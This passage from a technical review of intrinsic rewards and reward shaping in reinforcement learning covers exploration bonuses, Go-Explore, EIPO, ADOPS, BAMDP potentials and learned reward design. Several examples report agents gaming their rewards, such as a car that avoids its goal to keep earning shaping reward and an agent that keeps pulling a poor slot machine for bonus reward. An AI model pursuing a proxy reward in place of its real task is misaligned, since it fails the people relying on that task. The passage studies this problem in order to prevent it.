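The noisy-television problem also accounts for the forward-model agent's 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The randomness here came from sticky actions, a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action. The agent could not predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary between two rooms, so it moved back and forth there and kept earning a reward for its prediction errors.

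With random network distillation, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, passed between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

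*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent's attraction to skulls in *Montezuma's Revenge* as a version of the noisy television problem. But Burda and colleagues report that the agent turned to the skulls after collecting the points it knew how to get, so it mainly lost time in which it might have found more. The 2025 paper still used random network distillation as its baseline on this game, because earlier methods meant to keep an intrinsic reward from distorting the task had failed to outperform that baseline.

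The bonus also does little to encourage patience. The first level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, and the player must open the two final doors to finish. The agent therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them earns points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that their agent got too little intrinsic reward for saving keys, and it saved them only rarely, by accident.

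### Whether the bonuses beat random exploration

These results come from different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so they don't show how much each bonus contributes. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares several bonuses on the same agent.

The researchers used Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. They compared ε-greedy exploration with bonuses based on pseudo-counts (from two density models), Pathak and colleagues' forward-model error, and random network distillation. They also tested Noisy Networks, which explores by adding random noise to the network's weights instead of using a bonus. They trained every agent for 200 million frames with sticky actions and averaged the results over five runs. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual.

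On that game, all the bonuses eventually beat ε-greedy, and pseudo-counts and the newer random network distillation both averaged close to 5,000 points. On the other six games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore and sparsely rewarded, ε-greedy generally did as well as the bonuses, and on Gravitar it did clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by a similar amount in others. Only Noisy Networks improved noticeably on ε-greedy overall.

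The scores a quarter of the way through training show how uneven the effects were:

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts (original density model) | Forward-model error | Random network distillation | Noisy Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,790 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 951 | 991 | 904 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,443 | 1,435 | 1,220 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 12,156 | 320 | 96 |
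| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 5,037 | 4,433 |
| Up and Down | 15,097 | 9,151 | 14,622 | 13,116 | 39,546 |

*Average score after 50 million frames.*

With five runs per game, one exceptional run could account for a figure like the 12,156 in Private Eye.

Taïga and colleagues then tested whether the choice of tuning game or the length of training explained the bonuses' poor results. Tuning on five other games instead of Montezuma's Revenge raised scores on those five but did not make the bonuses better elsewhere. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games, except for random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge. They concede that tuning for the longer training would probably have improved the results.

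A more serious objection is that the study used only the formula for random network distillation, as Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) note in an earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. It omitted other techniques from the original paper that were critical to the method's performance, though these might have helped the other bonuses too. It also used a discount factor of 0.99, whereas Burda and colleagues had found that raising it to 0.999 for the game's own reward greatly improved results on Montezuma's Revenge. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the bonuses on their own, but not of the best systems built around them, such as Agent57.

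The comparison also shows how much the value of a bonus depends on the learner. On Venture, PPO scored 0 alone and 1,859 with random network distillation, while Rainbow reached 1,460 with ε-greedy exploration and no bonus after only 50 million frames. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the bonus's benefit, because it stores past steps and learns more often from the important ones. A rare success can then shape its behaviour even if no bonus leads the agent to repeat it. This fits the optimal reward problem, in which the best internal reward depends on the particular agent's limits.

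### Going back before exploring

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) attributes the difficulty of exploration to two failures. The first, called detachment, occurs when the agent loses track of promising places. Suppose a maze has two long corridors. The agent explores half of the left one, using up the bonus there, and then starts its next attempt in the right one. The unexplored half of the left corridor still has a bonus, but the path to it no longer does, and the agent may have forgotten the way.

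The second failure is derailment, in which random exploration stops the agent from getting back to a place it has found. Suppose a place is 100 steps away and one wrong step ruins the attempt. An agent that knows the way but picks one of two actions at random 10% of the time gets there in about 0.6% of its attempts (0.95^100).

Ecoffet and colleagues' method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens into cells. It picks a cell, returns to it without exploring on the way, and takes random actions from there. It archives any new cell with the actions that led to it, and replaces the route to a known cell when it finds a better one. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, compares this to lighting the rooms of a house, always moving on to adjacent ones.

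In the main experiments, Go-Explore returns to a cell by restoring a saved state of the game, which is instant and never fails. The resulting action sequences may fail if the game behaves slightly differently, so a second phase uses the best ones as demonstrations and trains a policy with sticky actions to match or improve on them.

The resulting policies beat the average human on all eleven games that Ecoffet and colleagues focused on. On Montezuma's Revenge, they averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same conditions. On Pitfall!, they averaged 6,954 points with sticky actions, and no earlier agent had scored under that condition. Badia and colleagues' agent had scored 8,400, but without sticky actions. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by the player's room, position, level and keys instead of by shrunken screens, the average on Montezuma's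 Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

The most direct comparison with a bonus used a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for picking up an object and putting it on the correct one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus earned extra rewards for touching the object, but it never learned to grasp reliably and never found the shelf reward. Go-Explore found ways to fill all four shelves with about a fiftieth as much experience, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials. Go-Explore and the count-based agent used the same cells, so knowledge of what to count cannot explain the difference. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute it to derailment.

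Go-Explore does not include novelty in its reward, so the agent cannot learn to pursue novelty at the expense of the task. A real robot cannot jump back to a saved state, but Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to earlier states by following a learned policy. For robots, they expect designers to follow the usual practice of training in simulation first.

Text is easier to restore, because a program can cut an answer at any word and continue from there. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) applies the idea to language models by going back to the points where the model's predictions were least certain and trying other continuations.

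## Keeping intrinsic rewards from displacing the task

Unlike Go-Explore, most agents that seek novelty maximise a weighted sum,

$$r_E+\lambda\,r_I$$

where r_E is the objective reward, r_I is the intrinsic reward, and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. The best policy for this sum may not be the best policy for r_E.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows on a small map how intrinsic reward can displace the task. The agent earns a task reward of 1 for every step it stays at a spot at the top. A corridor at the bottom contains dots that appear in new places each episode, so it keeps providing intrinsic reward. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps, the top spot is ten steps away, and the corridor gives an intrinsic reward of 1 per step, weighted by λ. Ignoring discounting, going to the top earns 40 and staying in the corridor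 earns 50λ. The top is therefore better when λ is 0.5, because the corridor earns only 25. When λ is 1, the corridor earns 50, and an agent that maximises the sum perfectly collects no task reward.

The corridor yields more reward than the top spot whenever λ is above 0.8. If the top spot gave only 0.1 per step, the corridor would yield more whenever λ was above 0.08. A designer who doesn't know how much reward the task offers therefore can't tell which weights are safe. Even a safe weight can mislead the agent during training, because the agent gets reward only in the corridor until it finds the top spot. In Chen and colleagues' test, an agent with random network distillation did worse than one with the objective reward alone.

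### Adjusting the weight during training

The simplest remedy is to reduce λ to zero during training. The agent then trains on the objective reward alone, so the bonus can no longer change which policy is best. Forbes and colleagues tried this on Montezuma's Revenge with a schedule adapted from Behboudian and colleagues, in which the bonus reaches zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Removing the bonus made the best policy for the task optimal again, but it also left the agent with the sparse reward it had been unable to learn from without a bonus.

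Chen and colleagues adjust the weight according to how the agent is doing. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from a constraint: the policy that maximises the sum must earn as much objective reward as the best policy for r_E alone. Nobody knows how much that is, so the method trains a second policy on r_E and uses its return instead. The first policy, which I will call the mixed policy, maximises

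$$(1+\alpha)\,r_E+\lambda\,r_I$$

and the method updates α by

$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha-\beta\,\big[J_E(\text{mixed})-J_E(\text{task})\big]$$

where J_E is the objective return of each policy and β is a step size. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.01. If the mixed policy earns 30 and the task policy earns 40, α rises to 1.1 and the objective reward counts for more. If the mixed policy earns 50, exploration is paying off, and α falls to 0.9.

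Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with PPO and random network distillation, using at least five runs per game. They measured how often one method outscored another across games and runs. Random network distillation with a fixed weight beat PPO without a bonus 49% of the time, so on average the bonus made no difference, much as Taïga and colleagues had found. EIPO beat PPO without a bonus 65% of the time and beat a version with a steadily shrinking bonus 59% of the time.

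On the games where a fixed bonus already helped, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than the fixed bonus's, but the margins of error were far too wide to show a real difference. EIPO's gain therefore comes mainly from games where the fixed bonus would have hurt performance.

No fixed weight worked well across the games that Chen and colleagues examined more closely. In James Bond, which researchers regard as easy to explore, a large bonus did better than a small one. In most games α rose during training, so the agent moved from exploring to scoring. In Carnival, however, α fell near the end while the score jumped, a change that a shrinking bonus would not have allowed.

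EIPO does not guarantee good task performance, because it compares the mixed policy with the best task policy found so far. If both converge on the same poor strategy, the constraint holds and α stops changing. The gains were also less consistent when the researchers replaced random network distillation with Pathak and colleagues' forward-model error, possibly because the starting value of α and the step size need tuning for each kind of bonus.

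### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

A designer can also use one policy to explore and train a second on the experience the first gathers, using only the task reward. Because the second policy never receives the exploration bonus, the bonus cannot change that policy's objective. Şimşek and Barto used this arrangement in 2006, and the family of policies in Badia and colleagues' agent works in a similar way.

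Q-learning suits this arrangement because it can learn from actions that another policy chose. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO need experience from the policy they are improving, or a correction for the difference. If the task policy would take an action with probability 0.9 and the explorer takes it with probability 0.1, the correction counts that step nine times. Over ten such steps in a row, the factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so a single attempt can outweigh all the others.

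EIPO also trains one policy on the other's experience, and it limits these factors by assuming that the two policies are similar. Chen and colleagues compared EIPO with a method by Schäfer and colleagues that penalises the explorer for differing from the task policy. On the games where a bonus helps, Schäfer's method averaged about 1.5 times the score of PPO alone, while an ordinary bonus averaged about 385 times that score. Very large gains on a few games probably dominate the second average, but the penalty evidently prevented most of the useful exploration.

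An explorer that is separate from the task policy can still waste episodes. If it spends all of them among the dots in the bottom corridor, the task policy gets no data from the top spot.

### Taking the bonus back

The conversion that Forbes, Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2024 lets the agent collect its intrinsic reward as usual, then deducts all of it on the last step of the episode. The deduction must grow with the delay to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 leads to a deduction of 0.1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.27, a hundred steps later. Discounted back to the step of the bonus, that deduction is worth exactly −0.1, so the two cancel. No policy can gain from the bonus over a whole episode, provided each step's bonus does not depend on later actions.

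This worked in small worlds, where episodes lasted at most 640 steps and the deduction could be about 620 times the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, an episode can last 4,500 steps, and the factor exceeds 10¹⁹. When Forbes and colleagues tried the method there in 2025, the agent almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored. A later variant deducts each bonus after a fixed delay instead. Shorter delays did better, but even with a one-step delay, which did best, the agent scored significantly less than with ordinary random network distillation.

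These methods make the total bonus the same for every action, which is more than the task requires. For example, adding the objective reward a second time doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged, even though the extra reward depends entirely on the agent's actions. A method that later deducted this extra reward would discard useful guidance.

Forbes and colleagues therefore change a bonus only when it would reverse the agent's preferences. Their method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), keeps separate estimates of the objective and intrinsic returns. Suppose that, under the current policy, the estimates from some state are an objective return of 1 and an intrinsic return of 0.5, a total of 1.5.

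| Action | Objective return | Intrinsic return | Total | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | Lower by slightly more than 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | None |
| C | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | Raise by 0.3 |

Actions A and B are worse for the task than the current policy, so their totals must stay below 1.5. Action C is better for the task, so its total must be at least 1.5. The agent can earn intrinsic reward throughout training as long as these conditions hold.

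The proof that the correction preserves the best policies uses the true returns and assumes training settles only on stable policies, roughly those that no change to a single action would improve. In practice the agent has only estimates of the returns, which are poor at first, so one variant introduces the correction gradually. Over 20 runs on Montezuma's Revenge, this variant scored significantly higher than ordinary random network distillation (p = 0.038), and all the variants clearly beat the shrinking bonus. These results come from one game, and the evidence for an advantage over the ordinary bonus is modest given that the researchers tried several variants.

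The experiment also removed a distortion in the objective rewards. Burda and colleagues had limited each reward to between −1 and 1, a common practice in Atari research that makes rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 count the same. Forbes and colleagues divided the rewards by 1,000 instead, so that the agent still had a reason to prefer the larger one.

### Knowledge as part of the state

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object to deducting an information bonus at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They propose a framework that covers both intrinsic and shaped rewards by treating the agent's knowledge as part of its state.

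Their framework is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The agent begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each way its world might work. Its state is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is its physical situation and h is the full history of its observations, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm is a policy for this larger process because it chooses an action for each history. The best such policy is that of the Bayes-optimal agent, which Kolter and Ng used as their standard.

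Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed earns 21 per step. Moving to or from a nearby bush costs 5. There is a 10% chance that eating the bush earns 150 per step, and otherwise it earns nothing. With γ at 0.95, staying on the weed forever has a return of 21/0.05 = 420. If the caterpillar tries the bush once, then stays if there is food and goes back if not, the expected return is

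$$-5+0.95\left[0.1\cdot\frac{150}{0.05}+0.9\left(0-5\cdot 0.95+0.95^2\cdot\frac{21}{0.05}\right)\right]\approx 600$$

The Bayes-optimal caterpillar therefore tries the bush. A caterpillar that plans as if its beliefs will never change compares only fixed policies. Moving to the bush and staying there whatever happens has an expected return of 280, so it stays on the weed and never learns whether the bush is better. Many standard learning algorithms make the same mistake because they ignore the value of acting on what they learn.

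A pseudo-reward can correct this. A bonus of 60 for the first bite of the bush is just enough to make the short-sighted caterpillar plan a visit, after which it knows where to eat. If every bite earned the bonus, however, the caterpillar would get 60 per step at an empty bush and only 21 on the weed, so it would stay at the bush and starve.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The framework gives an exact expression for what an agent loses by misjudging its options. If V\* and Q\* are the true values for the Bayes-optimal agent, and the agent always takes the action a_t with the highest estimated value, then its expected shortfall, or regret, is

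$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t,h_t)-Q^*(s_t,h_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

where the average is over the histories that the agent itself produces. For the caterpillar that never leaves the weed, V\* is 600 at every step. Eating once and then behaving optimally is worth 21 + 0.95 × 600 = 591, so each bite costs 9. The discounted sum is 9/0.05 = 180, exactly the difference between 600 and 420.

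An error in the estimates therefore does no harm unless it changes which action ranks highest. A pseudo-reward helps when it makes a better action rank highest, even if the resulting estimates are inaccurate.

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h)=\underbrace{V^*(s,h)-V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}}+\underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

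Here h₀ is the initial history, before the agent has learned anything. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth if the agent still had only its initial beliefs. The value of information is how much that worth changes because of what the agent has since learned.

For a caterpillar on the bush, the value of opportunity is about 637. If it finds food there, its total value rises to 3,000, so the information is worth about 2,363. If the bush is empty, its total value falls to 394, so by this definition the information is worth −243. The average is about 18, but a reward equal to the realised value of information would punish the caterpillar nine times out of ten for checking. Intrinsic rewards usually avoid this by measuring the amount of information instead, but they may then reward useless information.

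The two parts give a way to classify pseudo-rewards by the mistake they correct:

| What the pseudo-reward signals | Examples |
|---|---|
| Information is valuable | Visit counts, prediction error, information gain, skill discovery, a bonus for varied actions |
| Some situations are better than the agent expects | Getting nearer a goal, reaching a subgoal, a robot keeping close to a ball |
| Some situations are worse than the agent expects | Penalties for surprise or for overextending a robot's joints |
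| Information is valuable, and some situations are better than expected | Optimistic value bonuses, completing a necessary subtask for the first time |
| Information is valuable, and some situations are worse than expected | Empowerment |

A pseudo-reward misleads the agent when it does not match the true value. A penalty for surprise suits a driverless taxi if unpredictable traffic is dangerous. But if the penalty also covers the changing adverts in Times Square, the taxi will take needless detours around the square. The noisy television is the opposite case, where surprise earns a reward but the information is worthless.

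In worlds with predators or flowing lava, agents rewarded for empowerment hid in small corners or built barricades, though researchers had usually expected empowerment to draw them to places with many options, such as the middle of a room. Lidayan and colleagues also use the classification to explain this result. This explanation separates empowerment into a reward for varied actions and a penalty for situations where actions stop having predictable effects. An agent that a predator has caught can no longer affect anything, so a cramped but safe corner is better.

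### Potentials over histories

A potential can also depend on the agent's history, so that it rewards progress in learning as well as progress towards a goal:

$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$$

Lidayan and colleagues prove that a pseudo-reward preserves the Bayes-optimal learning algorithm in every such problem if and only if it has this form. The argument follows Ng and colleagues' original theorem, with histories in place of states. An algorithm within ε of the best shaped return is also within ε of the best objective return.

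This theorem applies directly to meta-learning, where one program searches for a good learning algorithm for another. In the first experiment, the inner agent had ten pulls on two slot machines, without knowing which paid out with probability 0.1 and which with probability 0.9. The outer program initially produced agents that switched machines too often, so the researchers set the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever machine paid out first. Across ten runs, the outer program found good strategies sooner and still converged on the best one.

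When the researchers used the same count directly as a reward, the outer program settled on an agent that stuck too closely to the first machine that paid. If the poor machine pays on the first pull and then fails three times, the agent can be about 99% sure that it has the wrong machine. Switching would add about 4.8 to the expected payout over the remaining six pulls. But the count is now 4, so sticking earns 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 45 in extra reward, while switching earns 6 × 4 = 24. The agent keeps pulling the poor machine because the 21 it gains in extra reward outweighs the 4.8 it loses in expected payout.

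### Potentials that can only rise

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a further condition because the agent improves its policy from one episode to the next, while its history continues across episodes. The potential at the end of an episode therefore stays in the return, and a policy could increase its return by raising that potential.

Lidayan and colleagues' second theorem deals with this leftover term. It requires a potential that never falls during training and has an upper limit. Such a potential converges, so the advantage a policy can gain from it shrinks towards zero. For any ε above zero, there is a point in training after which any policy the agent adopts that maximises the shaped return has an objective return within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes episodes of equal length, so if an episode ends early, the designer has to add the shaping rewards that the remaining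 steps would have given.

The second experiment had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 per pull. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. If γ is 0.9 and the agent has tried n levers, pulling a new lever gives a shaping reward of 0.9(n + 1) − n, while pulling an old one gives 0.9n − n. The new lever always gives 0.9 more, which is enough to encourage the agent to try it but far less than the 10 from the correct lever. With this shaping reward, DQN tried more levers on average than with ε-greedy exploration alone, and still learned to pull the correct lever every time.

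For comparison, another agent received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls, a measure of how varied they were. With natural logarithms, an agent that cycles through ten different levers earns a bonus of about 23 per step. If one of those levers is the correct one, the agent's total reward averages about 24 per step, compared with 10 for pulling the correct lever every time. In the experiment, the agent kept switching between the correct lever and others.

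The third experiment used Mountain Car, where the car must first climb the opposite slope to build up speed. The researchers trained PPO with three rewards for distance from the lowest point of the valley:

| Added reward | Result over ten runs |
|---|---|
| Current displacement | The car went further early on, then learned to avoid the goal |
| Potential equal to current displacement | The best policy stayed the same, but learning did not improve |
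| Potential equal to the greatest displacement so far | The car learned to reach the goal sooner |

The first reward was four times the displacement, and each step carried a penalty of 1. A car that kept its average displacement above 0.25 therefore gained reward on average per step, and reaching the goal would have ended the episode and those gains. A small enough multiple would have avoided this, but the designer would have had to find it.

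Basing the potential on the car's current displacement removed the incentive to avoid the goal. However, the car lost the reward for climbing each time it rolled back, which is how it builds up speed. When the potential was based on the greatest displacement so far, rolling back did not lower it, and the car earned more reward only by exceeding that maximum. The researchers smoothed the maximum so that one lucky climb did not use up the reward before the car had learned to repeat the climb.

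### The limits of a guarantee at convergence

These theorems concern the best policy or what happens late in training, and a bounded learner may never reach either. Suppose the agent with 100 levers stops exploring after trying 40. Its potential has stopped rising, but its policy does not maximise the shaped return, because trying another lever would increase it. The second theorem does not apply, so the agent may never find the correct lever.

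Lidayan and colleagues also give a bound for an algorithm that plans only k steps ahead. If R_max and φ_max are the largest sizes of the objective reward and the potential, its regret is at most

$$2\gamma^k\left(\phi_{\max}+R_{\max}\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With γ at 0.95 and both maximums at 1, the bound is about 0.24 for a look-ahead of 100 steps and about 24 for a look-ahead of 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 20, so the bound guarantees nothing for the 10-step look-ahead.

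Bahrpeyma makes the more general point that such results show that a pseudo-reward is safe, but not that it is helpful. He cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to every potential noticeably changed how well neural-network agents learned. In theory, the constant shifts every policy's return equally, but it also changes the values that the network has to learn. With γ at 0.99, for example, adding 10 to every potential lowers the reward for each step by 0.1.

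Requiring a potential to eventually stop rising also rules out some of the most useful intrinsic rewards. For example, the bird that could not see the worm needed its recency reward throughout its life. If the potential had levelled off, the bird would eventually have received almost the same reward for every action.

Designers also have to find a suitable potential by hand. To convert Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward, Lidayan and colleagues split it into two parts. One is an ordinary potential that is high in places that are unfamiliar according to a fixed model. The other is the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached on a fixed set of examples. This accuracy cannot keep rising while the agent watches a noisy television.

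In a row of eight states with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end, a strong enough ordinary curiosity reward made the agent watch the television. With the converted reward, the agent learned to reach the far end sooner than it did without any added reward. But the researchers wrote the fixed model themselves, and its potential rose from 0 at the start to 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four, so it also pointed towards the goal. The accuracy part also helped on its own, though the researchers had chosen its examples too.

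Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion is "a manual process" but describe it as straightforward. Turning a measure into a potential is indeed easy, but it is hard to choose a measure that will help the agent, as the two potentials in Mountain Car show.

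## Finding good rewards automatically

A designer who cannot tell which pseudo-reward will help can use a program to search for one. Singh and colleagues did this by brute force, trying 54,000 rewards for the agent with the two boxes. Later methods search with two loops. An inner loop trains an agent on a candidate reward, or has it plan with that reward. An outer loop measures the agent's objective return and changes the reward to increase that return.

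Trying every candidate is feasible only if the reward has a few adjustable numbers. A neural network that computes rewards can have a million, so the outer loop can instead use a gradient to determine which way to change each one.

### Tracing the objective return back to the reward

Let η stand for the numbers that define the internal reward, w for the numbers that define the agent's policy, and J for the objective return. The reward affects J only through the policy, so the chain rule gives

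$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta}=\frac{dJ}{dw}\cdot\frac{dw}{d\eta}$$

The first factor is the ordinary policy gradient, which the agent can estimate from its attempts. The second is how much the policy that comes out of the inner loop would change if the reward changed. If the inner loop takes one step of size α on the internal return J_I, then

$$w'=w+\alpha\frac{\partial J_I}{\partial w},\qquad \frac{dw'}{d\eta}=\alpha\frac{\partial^2 J_I}{\partial w\,\partial\eta}$$

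Take a lock that opens after two correct presses, for an objective reward of 1. The agent gets the first press right with probability p = 1/(1+e^(−w)) and the second with a fixed probability of 0.5, so J = 0.5p. When it adjusts its first press, it considers only the reward for that press. The objective reward for the first press is always 0, so the agent learns nothing from it. The designer adds a bonus η for a correct first press and starts it at 0. With w at 0, p is 0.5, and one round of the search goes as follows:

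1. The expected bonus is ηp, and its slope in w is ηp(1−p) = 0.25η. With a step size of 4, the inner loop would move w to η, so dw′/dη = 1.
2. The slope of the objective return in w is 0.5p(1−p) = 0.125.
3. The product is 0.125. With an outer step size of 8, η rises from 0 to 1.
4. In the next inner update, w rises from 0 to 1 and p to 0.73. The objective return rises from 0.25 to 0.37.

The outer loop can estimate the slope in step 2 because one attempt in four opens the lock. On the lock with 20 presses, almost every early attempt would return 0, so the estimated slope would be 0 and η would not change. The outer loop relies on the agent to find objective reward, which it then makes better use of.

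### Planners that adjust their own rewards

A planning agent has no separate policy to train, because the planner turns the reward directly into behaviour. In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, therefore treated the reward's parameters as the parameters of the policy. Their agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(τQ), where Q is the value that the planner gives the action and τ sets how strongly the agent prefers high values. To get the gradient, the agent needs to know how Q depends on η:

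$$\nabla Q_d(s,a)=\nabla R_I(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,\nabla Q_{d-1}(s',b)$$

Here b is the action the agent would take in s' under the plan. This equation has the same form as the planning equation, with the gradient of the reward in place of the reward, so the agent can compute both at once. If a parameter is the bonus for standing on a certain square, the gradient is the expected discounted number of times the agent will stand there under the plan.

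After every step, the agent updates a running record z and then the reward itself:

$$z\leftarrow\beta z+\frac{\nabla\mu(a)}{\mu(a)},\qquad \eta\leftarrow\eta+\alpha\,r\,z$$

where μ(a) is the probability of the action it took, r is the objective reward, and β makes old choices count for less. Suppose the bird is at a fork and both directions are equally likely. The plan for going left counts a bonus square at 0.9, and the plan for going right does not include it. With τ at 1, going left adds 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the record for that bonus. If the bird eats a worm three steps later, β is 0.9 and nothing else has changed the record, z has shrunk to about 0.33 and the bonus rises by 0.33α. The square becomes more attractive because choosing it preceded a worm.

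The agent does all this within a single lifetime. Its first test was the three-corridor grid, with the worm visible from anywhere. When the reward had a separate number for every observation and action, agents of every planning depth approached the best possible performance. When the reward used a few recency features instead, agents that looked three to five steps ahead got there faster because they had fewer numbers to learn, but agents that looked less far ahead never got there. Adapting the reward made no difference at a depth of six, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere.

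Sorg and colleagues also gave the bird a false model in which the corridors had no walls between them. They prove that a full table of rewards can make up for any model, however bad. In the experiment, agents of every planning depth eventually behaved optimally, but the false model slowed learning more than tenfold, and the agent that did not plan learned fastest.

Another theorem shows that the rewards settle at a stable point, usually a local optimum, if the model is fixed and the step size shrinks over time. It does not apply to the experiments, because they kept the step size fixed and the agent was still learning its model in two of the four.

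The rewards in these tests were weighted sums of features that people had chosen. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) instead used a neural network that read the last four screens of an Atari game and gave a bonus for each action. The planner, UCT, simulated 100 continuations of the game, each 100 frames long, before each decision, and only the bonus changed with experience.

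One simulated step has little influence on a decision. Suppose 50 of the 100 simulations start with the chosen action, and the agent would choose that action half the time. Raising the reward ten decisions into one of those 50 simulations by a small amount x then changes the logarithm of the action's probability by only about 0.009x. A network applies what it learns to similar screens, so many small changes can add up. The estimates were also so noisy that the network diverged at first. Guo and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the running average of the objective reward from each reward, so that only better-than-usual results strengthened a bonus.

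After at most 5,000 games of training, the learned bonus significantly improved the planner's score on 18 of 25 games. It multiplied the score by more than ten on four of them and by two to ten on seven more. The planner ran the same amount of simulation in both cases, but each decision took 300 milliseconds with the bonus and 200 without it.

### Rewards for agents that learn

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards For Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the approach from planners to agents that learn a policy. The outer loop differentiates through the policy update, as in the example with two presses.

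A gradient through one update accounts only for the return immediately afterwards. Exploration often lowers the return at first and raises it only once the agent can use what it has found. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng and colleagues therefore measured the objective return over a lifetime of many episodes, so that a reward could score well even if it made early episodes worse, provided it improved later ones enough. The rewards they learned did drive the agent to explore.

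Designers usually have some idea of what should help, and it would be wasteful for the outer loop to start from nothing. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let the designer supply a shaped reward F as a hint. The agent trains on

$$R_I(s,a)=f(s,a)+c_1R(s,a)+c_2F(s,a)$$

where R is the objective reward and the outer loop adjusts the function f and the weights c₁ and c₂. If the hint leads the trained agent to a lower objective return, the outer loop can reduce c₂ to 0. If nothing keeps c₂ positive, it could even turn negative and make use of a hint that is reliably wrong.

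The outer loop could still train the agent on R alone, without the hint, which would leave the reward as sparse as before. To discourage this, Gupta and colleagues also let the outer loop choose the agent's discount factor during training, and they penalise high values. With a discount factor of 0.5, the reward for opening the 20-press lock is worth about 0.000002 at the first press. An agent can do well with such a low factor only if its internal reward indicates good actions almost at once. A reward of −1 for every step before the goal would not work, because it is frequent but doesn't show which actions lead to the goal.

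They found potential-based shaping of limited use to policy-gradient learners. Such a learner multiplies the return that follows an action by the direction that makes the action more likely. Over a whole episode, shaping subtracts the state's potential, Φ(s), from that return whichever action the agent takes, so it changes the noise in the updates but not their average. Suppose two actions are equally likely and have returns of 1 and 0. The learner's signal is 0.5 times the return after the first action and −0.5 times the return after the second, which gives 0.5 and 0. A potential of 0.5 makes both signals 0.25, which removes the noise. A potential of 10 makes them −4.5 and 5. The average is 0.25 in all three cases, but with a potential of 10 the learner needs far more attempts to detect it.

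A learned reward can also correct faults in the learning algorithm. The usual policy gradient drops a discount that the exact formula applies to later steps, so it can lead to a worse policy. Gupta and colleagues prove that a flexible enough internal reward can restore the exact update, assuming that the inner loop converges for every candidate reward. They report good policies even when the hints were misleading, in tests ranging from small problems to high-dimensional control.

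The best hint also changes as the agent improves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a dissertation at Saarland University, describes a teacher that chooses the reward that should most help the learner's current policy. In one test task, the agent must pick up a key before it goes to the goal. If the learner already fetches the key, another reward for fetching it would add little, but a reward for carrying the key towards the goal might help a lot. The teacher defines its rewards using a few simple features so that people can interpret them.

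However, this teacher must already know the best policy, so it can only train further learners on a task that has already been solved. A third method in the dissertation needs no teacher. The agent learns its own reward and adds exploration bonuses, which can produce the first successes that the outer loop depends on.

### Reward code from language models

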